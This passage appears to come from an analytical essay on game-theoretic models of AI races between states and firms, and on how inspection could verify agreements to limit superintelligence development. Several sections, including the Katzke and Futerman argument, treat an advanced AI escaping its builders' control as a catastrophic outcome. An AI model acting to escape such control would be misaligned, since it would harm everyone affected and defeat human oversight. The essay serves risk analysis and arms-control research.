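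The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the harm is large enough that everyone prefers restraint to a race, yet small enough that a lone cheat still profits. In RAND's model, this means c lies between zero and g. Dasdan argues that a hasty race could be dangerous enough to make winning worth less than nothing. If a lone cheat faces the same danger, T is below C and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

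One defense of the prisoner's dilemma is that the danger comes mostly from haste. A lone cheat with nobody close behind could be careful, so c would be small and k larger. But k must stay below g, or the game becomes chicken. Dasdan presents the whole case as conditional and says that it weakens if developers discount catastrophic risks. Even then, if all the rivals would prefer coordinated investment, a less serious dilemma might remain in which they waste money duplicating research and bidding for the same staff.

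### The case for a trust dilemma

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman begin *The Manhattan Trap* with the assumptions that people use to justify a race. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous:

- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres.
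- An AI that could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power would be just as dangerous to its maker if it escaped control. It would also probably have advanced very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
- Whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country too, which could end the liberal democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

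A state that wants to survive would therefore prefer mutual restraint to building its own project, and would build only if it expected its rival to build. Verification then only has to make each side confident enough that the other is not building, and because the required confidence is always below 100%, inspectors can miss some violations. Katzke and Futerman argue that verification "could be far from perfect", that trust would reinforce itself as each side saw the other complying, and that the prospect of conflict might be enough to enforce the agreement.

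They illustrate the game with payoffs of C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. (Their table has to be read with the column player's payoff first, because the usual order would give a harmony game, which contradicts the text.) With these payoffs, a state should comply if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to comply, a standard that would be easy for any inspectorate to meet.

But the low figure depends on S being only slightly worse than R. Katzke and Futerman say that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual racing widens, but in general it depends on two other gaps, C − T and R − S. If S were −80 instead of 0, the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual racing would still be nine points, but the state would need 91% confidence.

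The paper's assumptions suggest a low value for S, since it treats being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, no better than losing control of superintelligence. Suppose both outcomes have a value of 0 and secure survival has a value of 1. Suppose also that a lone builder always wins, that two racers have equal chances, and that any project has a probability u of destroying the state that builds it. Then C = 1, T = 1 − u, R = (1 − u)/2 and S = 0, and the confidence needed is (1 − u)/(1 + u). If u is 10%, the chance of losing control in one of the paper's illustrations, a state needs 82% confidence. If war and domestic upheaval raise u to 50%, it needs 33%.

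So imperfect verification can be enough, but how reliable it must be depends on how dangerous a project is to its own builder. Secrecy removes part of that danger, because a rival won't attack a project it doesn't know about. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that a rival could easily see. Their argument is therefore weakest against a violator that can hide its project.

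The same calculation shows that Ash is right that fear of a hidden winner makes an agreement harder to keep, but wrong that only a very high chance of doom could make one stable. In the model by ikaxas, how bad it is to lose the race doesn't change the point at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, but it does change how confident a state must be that the other will cooperate. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and the chance of losing control is 20%. A state then needs 44% confidence if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 80% if losing is as bad as doom.

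Enough trust makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to firms that learn of a rival's stop only after a delay and suspect that the rival may be a type that never stops. They consider the case where the technology is already so risky that each firm wants to stop if the other does. With little trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. An endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely in every equilibrium only when trust is high.

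### The case for a deadlock

Some people think the harm is small, or doubt that it is real, and expect large benefits from getting advanced AI soon. For them, a mutual slowdown gives up years of economic growth and medical progress in exchange for little or no protection. A commenter on ikaxas's essay notes that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. The loser of a race might also do quite well if it shared many of the winner's values or could adopt the technology later.

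RAND's model can't represent this view, because in it AGI arrives whatever the countries do and they lose nothing from delay. Suppose instead that each country loses y if both go slowly, but neither does if at least one accelerates. Then C − R becomes c − y and T − C becomes g + y − c. With g = 1.6 and y = 1, the game is a deadlock when c is below 1, a prisoner's dilemma when c is between 1 and 2.6, and a stag hunt when c is above 2.6. The earlier example with c = 2 becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 4 the game is still a stag hunt, but the confidence needed rises from 40% to 53%.

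The model by ikaxas also produces deadlock if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing. For example, if winning is worth 10, losing −6 and doom −90, both sides prefer a race when the chance of losing control is below about 2%. From there to 10% they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% they are in a stag hunt.

One government whose preferences fit the deadlock game is enough to prevent an agreement, but those preferences depend on its beliefs about risk, so evidence can change them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side sabotages the other. In the model, powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Adding existential and systemic risks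 that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Whether fear removes the wish to cheat

These two-choice models take the agreement's limit as given, but governments would negotiate it. This raises a serious objection to the trust-dilemma view, because two governments that fear AI will agree on a lower limit, and each may then be as tempted to exceed it as it would have been to exceed a higher one.

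Suppose each side chooses a level of AI development, a, and receives a private benefit of 12a minus a shared harm equal to the square of the two sides' combined level. The harm therefore grows faster as the combined level rises. The best equal limit is 1.5, which gives each side 18 − 9 = 9. If one side keeps to 1.5, the other does best by secretly choosing 4.5. The combined level is then 6, so the violator gets 54 − 36 = 18 and the complier gets 18 − 36 = −18.

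| | Agreed limit | Each side's payoff if both comply | Violator's level | Violator's payoff | Complier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harm | 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 18 | −18 |
| Harm doubled | 0.75 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 9 | −9 |

Doubling the harm halves the limit, but cheating still doubles the cheater's payoff. At the original limit, a small increase in one side's level brings that side a benefit of 12 per unit and harms each side by 6 per unit. The negotiators set the limit there because the total harm equals the benefit, but a cheat counts only its own share of the harm and so gains by going further. The same is true for any harm that rises smoothly, however steeply, as long as the agreement allows some development and sets the limit at the jointly best level.

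Greater fear does help enforcement by reducing the gain from cheating from 9 to 4.5. An expected penalty of 5 would therefore deter a violator in the second case but not in the first. The example is also a form of chicken. If both sides went to 4.5, each would get −27, so a complier that discovered the violation would prefer to stay at its limit and accept −18.

The temptation to cheat also arises when, as in Fudenberg and Koh, only the higher level causes harm and each side loses from its rival's progress. Suppose a side's payoff is 12 times its own level, minus 6 times its rival's, minus the square of the higher level. The best equal limit is then 3 each. As before, each side gets 9 if both comply, and a violator gets 18 by going to 6. Doubling the harm again halves the limit, the payoff and the gain from cheating. Rivalry causes the temptation here, because without the loss from the rival's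 progress, the best limit would be 6 and neither side would want to exceed it.

In this second version, the same two states can face either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma (stag hunt), depending on where they agree to stop. If they agree to stop at 3 when each could go to 6, the payoffs are C = 9, T = 18, R = 0 and S = −36, a prisoner's dilemma. If they agree to stop at 6 when each could go to 8, the payoffs are C = 0, T = −4, R = −16 and S = −40, a stag hunt. Beyond 6, a state loses more than it gains by going further, unless its rival does too. Mutual assurance alone can therefore keep states out of the most reckless kind of race, but the limit of 3, which would leave both better off, requires something that reduces the payoff from cheating.

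In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the corresponding point comes when one more step would raise a firm's profit by a smaller proportion than it adds to the risk of disaster. If firms can immediately see each other stop, no equilibrium takes the technology past that point. The AI Futures Project's Plan A aims for a deeper restriction. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the agreement has to be "trustless", meaning that each side gains from it even if it expects the other to try as hard as it can to cheat.

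### When a sharp danger threshold changes the answer

The objection fails if the harm jumps at a level that both sides know. In the first version of the example, with its limit of 1.5 each, if a combined level above 3 also causes a catastrophe that lowers each side's payoff by 50, a violator that goes to 4.5 gets 18 − 50 = −32 instead of the 9 it gets by complying. Any jump greater than 9 would remove the temptation. Katzke and Futerman can appeal to this kind of threshold, because they propose to ban superintelligence projects while leaving most other AI development alone.

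The limit has to be close to the threshold, though. If the catastrophe happened only above a combined level of 5, a violator could raise its own level to 3.5 and get a payoff of 17 without triggering it. A safety margin protects both sides from accidents, but it also leaves room for profitable cheating.

Both sides also need to know fairly precisely where the threshold is. Suppose they know only that it is between 3 and 13, with every point equally likely. Each extra unit then adds a 10% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 5. A violator can still gain slightly by moving from 1.5 to 2, which raises its payoff from 9 to 9.25. If research narrowed the range to between 3 and 8, each extra unit would add an expected loss of 10, and even a small violation would leave the violator worse off. Better knowledge of the threshold could therefore remove the incentive to violate without inspections,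 provided that both governments believed the research.

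## Allowing for a leader and a laggard

When two states have the same payoffs, an outcome where one complies and the other doesn't is stable only in a game of chicken, where each would rather be cheated than race. Unequal states can also reach this outcome if the leader in AI capability prefers to comply whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to race whatever the leader does. The only equilibrium is then for the leader to comply and the laggard to race.

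### Capability gaps and enmity

Most models of unequal rivals derive from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

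If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader always wins, but it has to lower its safety to Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap and e is enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4. To overtake, the laggard would have to lower its safety below 0.2, for a payoff of just under 0.2. Conceding gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it concedes. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it. The possibility that the laggard will lower its safety therefore raises the chance of disaster to 60%.

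In this model the smallest lead decides the race. Its best-known result, from Armstrong and his co-authors, is that teams usually take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) add luck in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and find that public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) add time in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, so a laggard can wait and perhaps catch up. A hostile laggard that is fairly close behind cuts corners, while one far behind gives up. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the original model is static, so neither side can watch the other and respond.

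### A pausing leader and a racing laggard

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replace the sliding scale of safety with two choices. A state can pause, which carries no risk, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Four quantities set the payoffs:

- Δ, the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and national wealth
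- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- L, the cost to each state of an uncontrolled superintelligence (the paper's own letter is C)
- σ, technological uncertainty

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −L, whoever causes it. L can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing the race.

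If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability. With Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice, 97% if only the leader races and 62% if only the laggard races.

Each state pauses if L is above a threshold, which depends on what the other state is doing. With B = 0.15/σ, the leader's thresholds are:

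- if the laggard pauses: (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1
- if the laggard races: (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The laggard's thresholds are the same as the leader's, but with P in place of 1 − P. Since P is more than one half, the laggard's thresholds are always higher. The laggard must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause, because it is less likely to win an orderly contest.

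Roussel and colleagues divide the combinations into four regions by which outcomes are stable. In "Preemption" both states race, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. In "Trust" either outcome can happen, as in a stag hunt. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races.

With Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the leader pauses against a pausing laggard at any positive L, and against a racing laggard if L is at least 1.35. The laggard pauses against a pausing leader only if L is at least 3.56. Subversion therefore occurs at every L from 1.35 to 3.56. The payoffs at L = 2 are as follows, with the leader's first.

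| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader's dominant choice is to pause, and the laggard's is to race. In the terms used for symmetric games, the leader's payoffs are those of a harmony game and the laggard's are those of a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, the laggard raises its own payoff by 0.09, lowers the leader's by 0.37 and creates a 5.7% chance of catastrophe. Because the leader loses so much more than the laggard gains, the two may be able to strike a bargain in which the leader shares technology in return for the laggard's compliance.

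The size of the gap determines whether the states face a problem of trust or of subversion. For two equal states, with σ and W unchanged, Trust covers values of L from 1.59 to 8.86 and Subversion doesn't occur. Under the formulas, Trust gives way to Subversion at a gap of 0.15 + σ × ln(0.85), or about 0.13 here. Below that gap, the leader would give up too much by pausing while its rival races, so it races too. Above it, the leader is far enough ahead to stay careful even if its rival races.

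### How the boundaries move

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the gap at 0.2.

| Assumption changed | Leader pauses against a racer if L is at least | Laggard pauses against a pauser if L is at least | Region at L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 15%) | 1.35 | 3.56 | Subversion |
| W = 0.7 | 0.65 | 2.19 | Subversion |
| W = 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.74 | Safe Harmony |
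| σ = 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.22 | Subversion |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.57 | Safe Harmony |
| Risk from racing 5% | 0.47 | 5.93 | Subversion |
| Risk from racing 30% | 4.31 | 1.79 | Trust |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, because losing matters less. More uncertainty (a higher σ) lowers the laggard's threshold, because a burst of speed then does less to change who wins. σ measures how much luck determines which state wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but that doesn't match their formulas, in which the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%.

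The 15% risk comes from surveys of experts. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance. But those researchers were judging the future of AI in general, not how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing. In the model, a higher risk also brings a proportionally larger gain in speed, so doubling the risk to 30% moves the example from Subversion to Trust. The laggard then fears its own project more, but pausing while the laggard races is no longer worthwhile for the leader.

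A bigger problem is that the risk is fixed. Suppose each state could choose any level of safety, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, with the other numbers as before. The leader would do better running a 5% risk than none against a laggard running a 15% risk, and the laggard would then cut its own safety. They would eventually settle at risks of about 23% for the leader and 34% for the laggard. The overall chance of catastrophe would then be about 26%, compared with less than 6% in the two-choice version. Roussel and colleagues defend the two choices as closer to how governments decide, and they suggest that a third option, more safety without a halt, might be rational in some narrow range. The calculation suggests that a leader's willingness to pause depends heavily on the absence of any intermediate option.

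The model also makes racing too attractive to a state that is hopelessly behind. Its laggard threshold rises with the gap, so the further behind a state is, the more fear it takes to stop it from racing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a distant laggard gives up. The models differ partly because in Roussel and colleagues' model, racing itself doesn't lower any state's payoff, and a racing project does harm only if it wins. At L = 2 and a gap of 0.5, the laggard gains less than 0.01 by racing. If a racing project lowered each state's payoff by 0.02, this laggard would pause, while the one at a gap of 0.2 would still race.

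### What a pause means in the model

Roussel and colleagues present their result as support for a moratorium on superintelligence. But when both states "pause" in their model, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The leader has an 88% chance of being that state. The Subversion region depends on "pause" meaning slow and careful development rather than a halt.

Suppose instead that a state that pauses really stops and cannot win. The risk of catastrophe is 15% whether one state races or both do. A state that races alone is certain to win, but if both race, each has some chance of winning. The leader's gain from joining the race, R − S, is therefore 0.85 × P × W, and the laggard's is 0.85 × (1 − P) × W. Both gains are positive however large L is, so a state that knows its rival is racing will race too, and asymmetric compliance is no longer an equilibrium.

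It can return, with the roles reversed, if two racers create more danger than one. Suppose the world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, L is still 2, and a two-sided race raises the risk to 30%. The leader races whatever the laggard does, so it is the state to worry about in this version. The laggard gets −0.30 by staying halted and −0.52 by joining in, so it stays halted. It has little to gain from a dangerous race that it would probably lose.

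Real agreements could fall anywhere between a full halt and careful development. A leader that slows without stopping can stay ahead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that rate at about 13% of the leader's full pace at the same capability and date.

Alternatively, the leader might slow down only until the laggard catches up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader eventually waits for it if safety research is not too far behind, and then both firms keep pace with safety research. Whether the leader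 waits depends on what it expects to happen after the laggard catches up. In one example, a leader that slows down and then finds its rival still racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have gotten by racing from the start.

### Open refusal and secret violation

In all these equilibria, the leader knows that the laggard is racing and holds back anyway. Subversion is therefore a model of open refusal. The laggard could decline to sign, or sign and withdraw the next day, and the leader would still pause. In the example with L = 2, the laggard gets 0.21 whether it hides its project or announces it, so it has no reason to spend resources on concealment. Inspectors who exposed the project would not change the outcome unless the leader could respond in some way other than racing.

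Secrecy becomes valuable when the leader would respond by racing. Lower L from 2 to 1 and keep everything else the same. The leader still prefers to pause if the laggard does, but it now races if the laggard races. The laggard's payoffs are then:

- 0.12 if it complies
- −0.05 if it races openly and the leader follows
- 0.26 if it races while the leader believes that it is complying

This laggard would rather break the agreement secretly than keep it, and would rather keep it than break it openly. The leader can easily accept its promise, because pausing is better for the leader if it thinks there is more than a 14% chance that the laggard is complying. But a leader that knew the laggard's payoffs would expect it to cheat and would race from the start, and the game would end in Preemption. Both states would be worse off, so the laggard might welcome inspectors who could prove that it was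 complying.

A greater fear of catastrophe can make secret violation less of a concern without making the laggard comply. The laggard's best choice against a pausing leader is the same at L = 1 and L = 2, but whether the leader would respond changes. In this model, a government that says publicly that it will be careful whatever its rival does lets that rival race without fear of a response.

### An experiment on falling behind

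In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people who fall behind take more risks. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected total of nine rounds.

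In a single round, each player earned 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. These payoffs form a deadlock, since both players earn more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe. But whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or half that in a tie, and a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

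This accumulated risk changes the game. The table shows the expected totals for players who make the same choice every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | C | T | R | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

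When the maximum risk is above about 13%, both players do better if both always choose Safe, which makes the race a social dilemma. Between about 13% and 51%, it is a prisoner's dilemma, but none of the three groups had a maximum risk in that range. Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, and a single Unsafe move was very tempting. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, it won the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the group with a 90% maximum risk.

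Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, also didn't predict how they played. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose players chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others (an effect of about a third of a standard deviation).

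The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis. The clearest is that players copied each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (p = 0.11). After rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players further ahead more likely to choose it again.

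Cause and effect are also hard to separate here, because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Humans Are More Diverse* about their own version of the game, in which AI models play. They also reproduced the main estimates from the human experiment almost exactly, but they used the same data and their team includes both of the original researchers, so this checks the calculations but isn't independent evidence for the finding. The AI models varied widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds of the two-player game, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people.

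The experiment offers some support for the idea that one state's risk-taking provokes the other's. It is much weaker evidence about a laggard like the one in Roussel and colleagues' model. The players started level, so they fell behind only through their own and their opponent's choices. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would hurt both sides. The players had signed no agreement and saw each other's choices after every round, so they could not cheat in secret.

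## Adding inspection and the chance of being caught

Governments have to rely on inspectors, satellites and spies to learn whether a rival is complying, which detect only some violations. The simplest way to model this is to add a detection probability q, the chance that the other side learns of a violation in time to respond.

### A running example

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan builds the four payoffs from survival, control and cost. Surviving is worth 1 to each state even if its rival controls advanced AI. Sole control adds 4, and an equal share adds 2. A catastrophe destroys all of this value. Its probability is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. An active programme costs 0.8 and a pause costs 0.2, whether or not a catastrophe follows.

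| Outcome for the state | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: both comply | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it alone defects | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both race | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it alone complies | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that cheats on a complier gains 0.7, because sole control adds 1.6 while the extra danger subtracts 0.3 and the extra cost subtracts 0.6. The second project adds twice as much risk as the first, which in RAND's model could produce a game of chicken. Here R stays above S, because a state that keeps waiting while its rival advances gives up all control.

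Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, and does not try to calibrate them. The example helps show how the parts fit together, but its percentages do not describe any real government.

### How much detection deters a violator

Suppose State B cheats while State A complies. With probability q, State A finds the project in time and resumes its own, so both end up with R. Otherwise B gets T. State B does at least as well by complying when C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T, which means

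q ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The figure is low because B stands to gain only 0.7 by cheating and to lose 1.5 if A finds out. It depends heavily on whether A would really resume its programme after discovering a violation. If A only made B close the hidden project and then carried on with the agreement, B would still get about 2.5 after being caught, and would be deterred only if detection were certain.

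The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | C | T | Payoff if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Sole control worth 8 instead of 4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Risk with one project 10% instead of 20% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 44% |
| Risk with one project 30% instead of 20% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Sanctions cost a caught violator another 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0 | 22% |

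As the value of control rises further, the required chance of being caught approaches 70% but never exceeds it, because a half share of control under the agreement also becomes more valuable. A careful violator is harder to deter than a reckless one because it expects less harm from its own project.

At the 32% threshold, the risk of being caught is enough to deter a rational violator, but an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. The threshold protects State A only if B's leaders weigh the odds roughly as the model assumes. Leaders who overestimate their ability to keep a violation secret might try anyway, as might a military agency acting without their knowledge. The official aim of nuclear safeguards, quoted in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), is similarly to deter states "by the risk of early detection".

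A government that wants real protection has to set a separate limit on how often an attempt may succeed. If it will tolerate a 10% success rate, it must detect 90% of attempts. In Gan's model, where findings arrive at random, this requires about six times as much monitoring as deterrence alone.

The 32% threshold also assumes that B is certain A will comply. With inspection in place, a lone defector's expected payoff becomes qR + (1 − q)T, and a lone complier's becomes qR + (1 − q)S. At 50% detection the four payoffs are C = 2.5, T = 2.1, R = 1.0 and S = 0.8, which make a stag hunt. Inspection has removed the temptation to cheat a faithful partner but not the fear of an unfaithful one. How much confidence each state needs in the other depends on how far detection exceeds the threshold:

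| Detection probability | Confidence needed in the other state |
|---|---|
| 35% | 79% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 3% |

An inspectorate that only just meets the deterrence threshold can therefore support an agreement only between states that already trust each other almost completely. For rivals, a higher chance of detection is worth paying for even if a 35% chance would deter everyone from cheating.

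### Why the inspector should commit in advance

So far q has been a fixed number, but inspections cost money and cause friction, so someone has to decide how many to carry out. Game theorists have studied this decision since the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a factory's output or over seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games in arms control*, a 1996 survey by Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and three co-authors, covers the field from Dresher's paper through the accounting of nuclear material to the missile, conventional-arms and chemical-weapons treaties of the 1980s and 1990s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how the same mathematics applies to auditing and environmental surveillance.

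The basic game adds only inspection to the running example. Suppose an inspection lowers State A's payoff by 0.1 and always finds a violation if there is one. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State B complies | State B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A inspects** | 2.4, 2.5 | 0.9, 1.0 |
| **State A does not inspect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If A always inspects, B complies, but then A stops inspecting to save money. If A never inspects, B violates, and then A wants to inspect again.

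In the only equilibrium, both states choose at random, each at the rate that makes the other indifferent between its two choices. State A inspects 32% of the time, which gives B an expected payoff of 2.5 whether it complies or violates. State B violates 25% of the time, because at that rate the 0.4 that A gains by catching a violation is offset, on average, by what A loses by inspecting.

Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's payoffs, so heavier sanctions, surprisingly, do not reduce violations. If sanctions cut a caught violator's payoff from 1.0 to 0, B still violates 25% of the time, and A responds by inspecting 22% of the time instead of 32%. Lowering the cost of inspection does reduce violations. If that cost falls from 0.1 to 0.02, violations fall from 25% to 5% and the inspection rate does not change.

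All of this changes if State A can announce an inspection rate beforehand and commit to it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, noticed that an inspector can openly declare its policy, whereas a state that has promised to comply can hardly declare that it will break its promise a quarter of the time. If A commits to a rate just above 32%, B's best choice is always to comply.

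| | Inspection rate | Violation rate | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decides each time | 32% | 25% | 2.03 | 2.5 |
| A commits in advance | just above 32% | 0% | 2.47 | 2.5 |

With commitment, State A carries out almost the same number of inspections and gets a much better result. As one would expect, a heavier penalty also lets A deter defection with fewer inspections.

Announcing inspections isn't enough, because once B believes the announcement and complies, every inspection finds nothing and A has a reason to stop paying for them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes the inspector as using a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. A treaty could achieve much the same by giving an inspectorate a fixed budget and choosing sites by public lottery.

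A also benefits from committing to inspect more often than the minimum needed to deter B. If sole control were worth slightly more to B than A thought, so that T was 3.4 instead of 3.2, the required rate would be 37.5%. At 32%, B would then violate every time and A's payoff would drop to about 0.7. Inspecting half the time instead of 32% of the time lowers A's payoff by only about 0.02, and it deters B at any T up to 4. If each inspection found only half the violations, A would have to inspect 64% of the time to deter B even at the original T of 3.2.

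### When the other side can count the inspections

In Dresher's game, unlike in a model with a single decision, the inspectee can count the inspector's visits, so it knows when the inspector has none left.

Suppose an inspector can make one visit in three months, and the inspected state would lose as much from a detected violation as it would gain from an undetected one. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should visit in the first month with probability one quarter. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to one third in the second month and to one in the third. The early probabilities are low because the state can cheat without being caught once the visit is over.

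Commitment doesn't solve this problem, because the inspected state complies while a visit remains and violates once none does. With one inspection, the state has a one in two chance of getting a month in which it can violate without being caught. A second inspection reduces that chance to one in seven, and a third removes it. Negotiators setting an annual quota of visits should therefore consider what happens after the last one. A right to at least one further inspection at any time may be more useful than several extra visits on a fixed schedule.

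Von Stengel reaches a more encouraging result for a game in which the inspected state can violate several times. The largest reward may come last, as when a series of thefts finally yields enough material for a nuclear bomb. If the penalty at each step is proportional to the reward at that step, the best inspection schedule depends only on how many periods and visits remain, so the inspector doesn't need to know how far a hidden project has got. Proportional penalties are a demanding condition for AI, because a project near completion might be beyond any penalty.

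### False alarms and automatic retaliation

Gan assumes that every finding is true. In practice, evidence can mislead. An undeclared building that draws a lot of power could hold a forbidden training run or an ordinary business that failed to fill in its forms. Inspectors can miss a violation or accuse a state that has complied.

Suppose State A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is cheating. Its inspectors raise an alarm in 60% of cases where B is cheating and in 5% of cases where it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is right:

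(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06/0.105, or about 57%.

Of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve cheating and produce 60 true alarms, and the other 900 would produce 45 false alarms. Silence is weaker evidence than an alarm here because it lowers the chance of cheating only from 10% to about 4.5%.

Now suppose the agreement says that an alarm ends it and both sides go back to racing. A complying state would then sometimes suffer the penalty too, which makes compliance less attractive. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, include this cost in their condition for deterrence. In the running example, with a false-alarm rate f, State B complies if

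(1 − f)(C − R) ≥ (1 − q)(T − R).

With no false alarms, inspectors must detect 32% of violations to deter cheating, as before. The required detection rate rises to 35% when the false alarm rate f is 5%, and to 45% when f is 20%. Inspectors who catch 60% of violations could raise false alarms up to 41% of the time and still deter cheating, so false alarms weaken deterrence surprisingly little.

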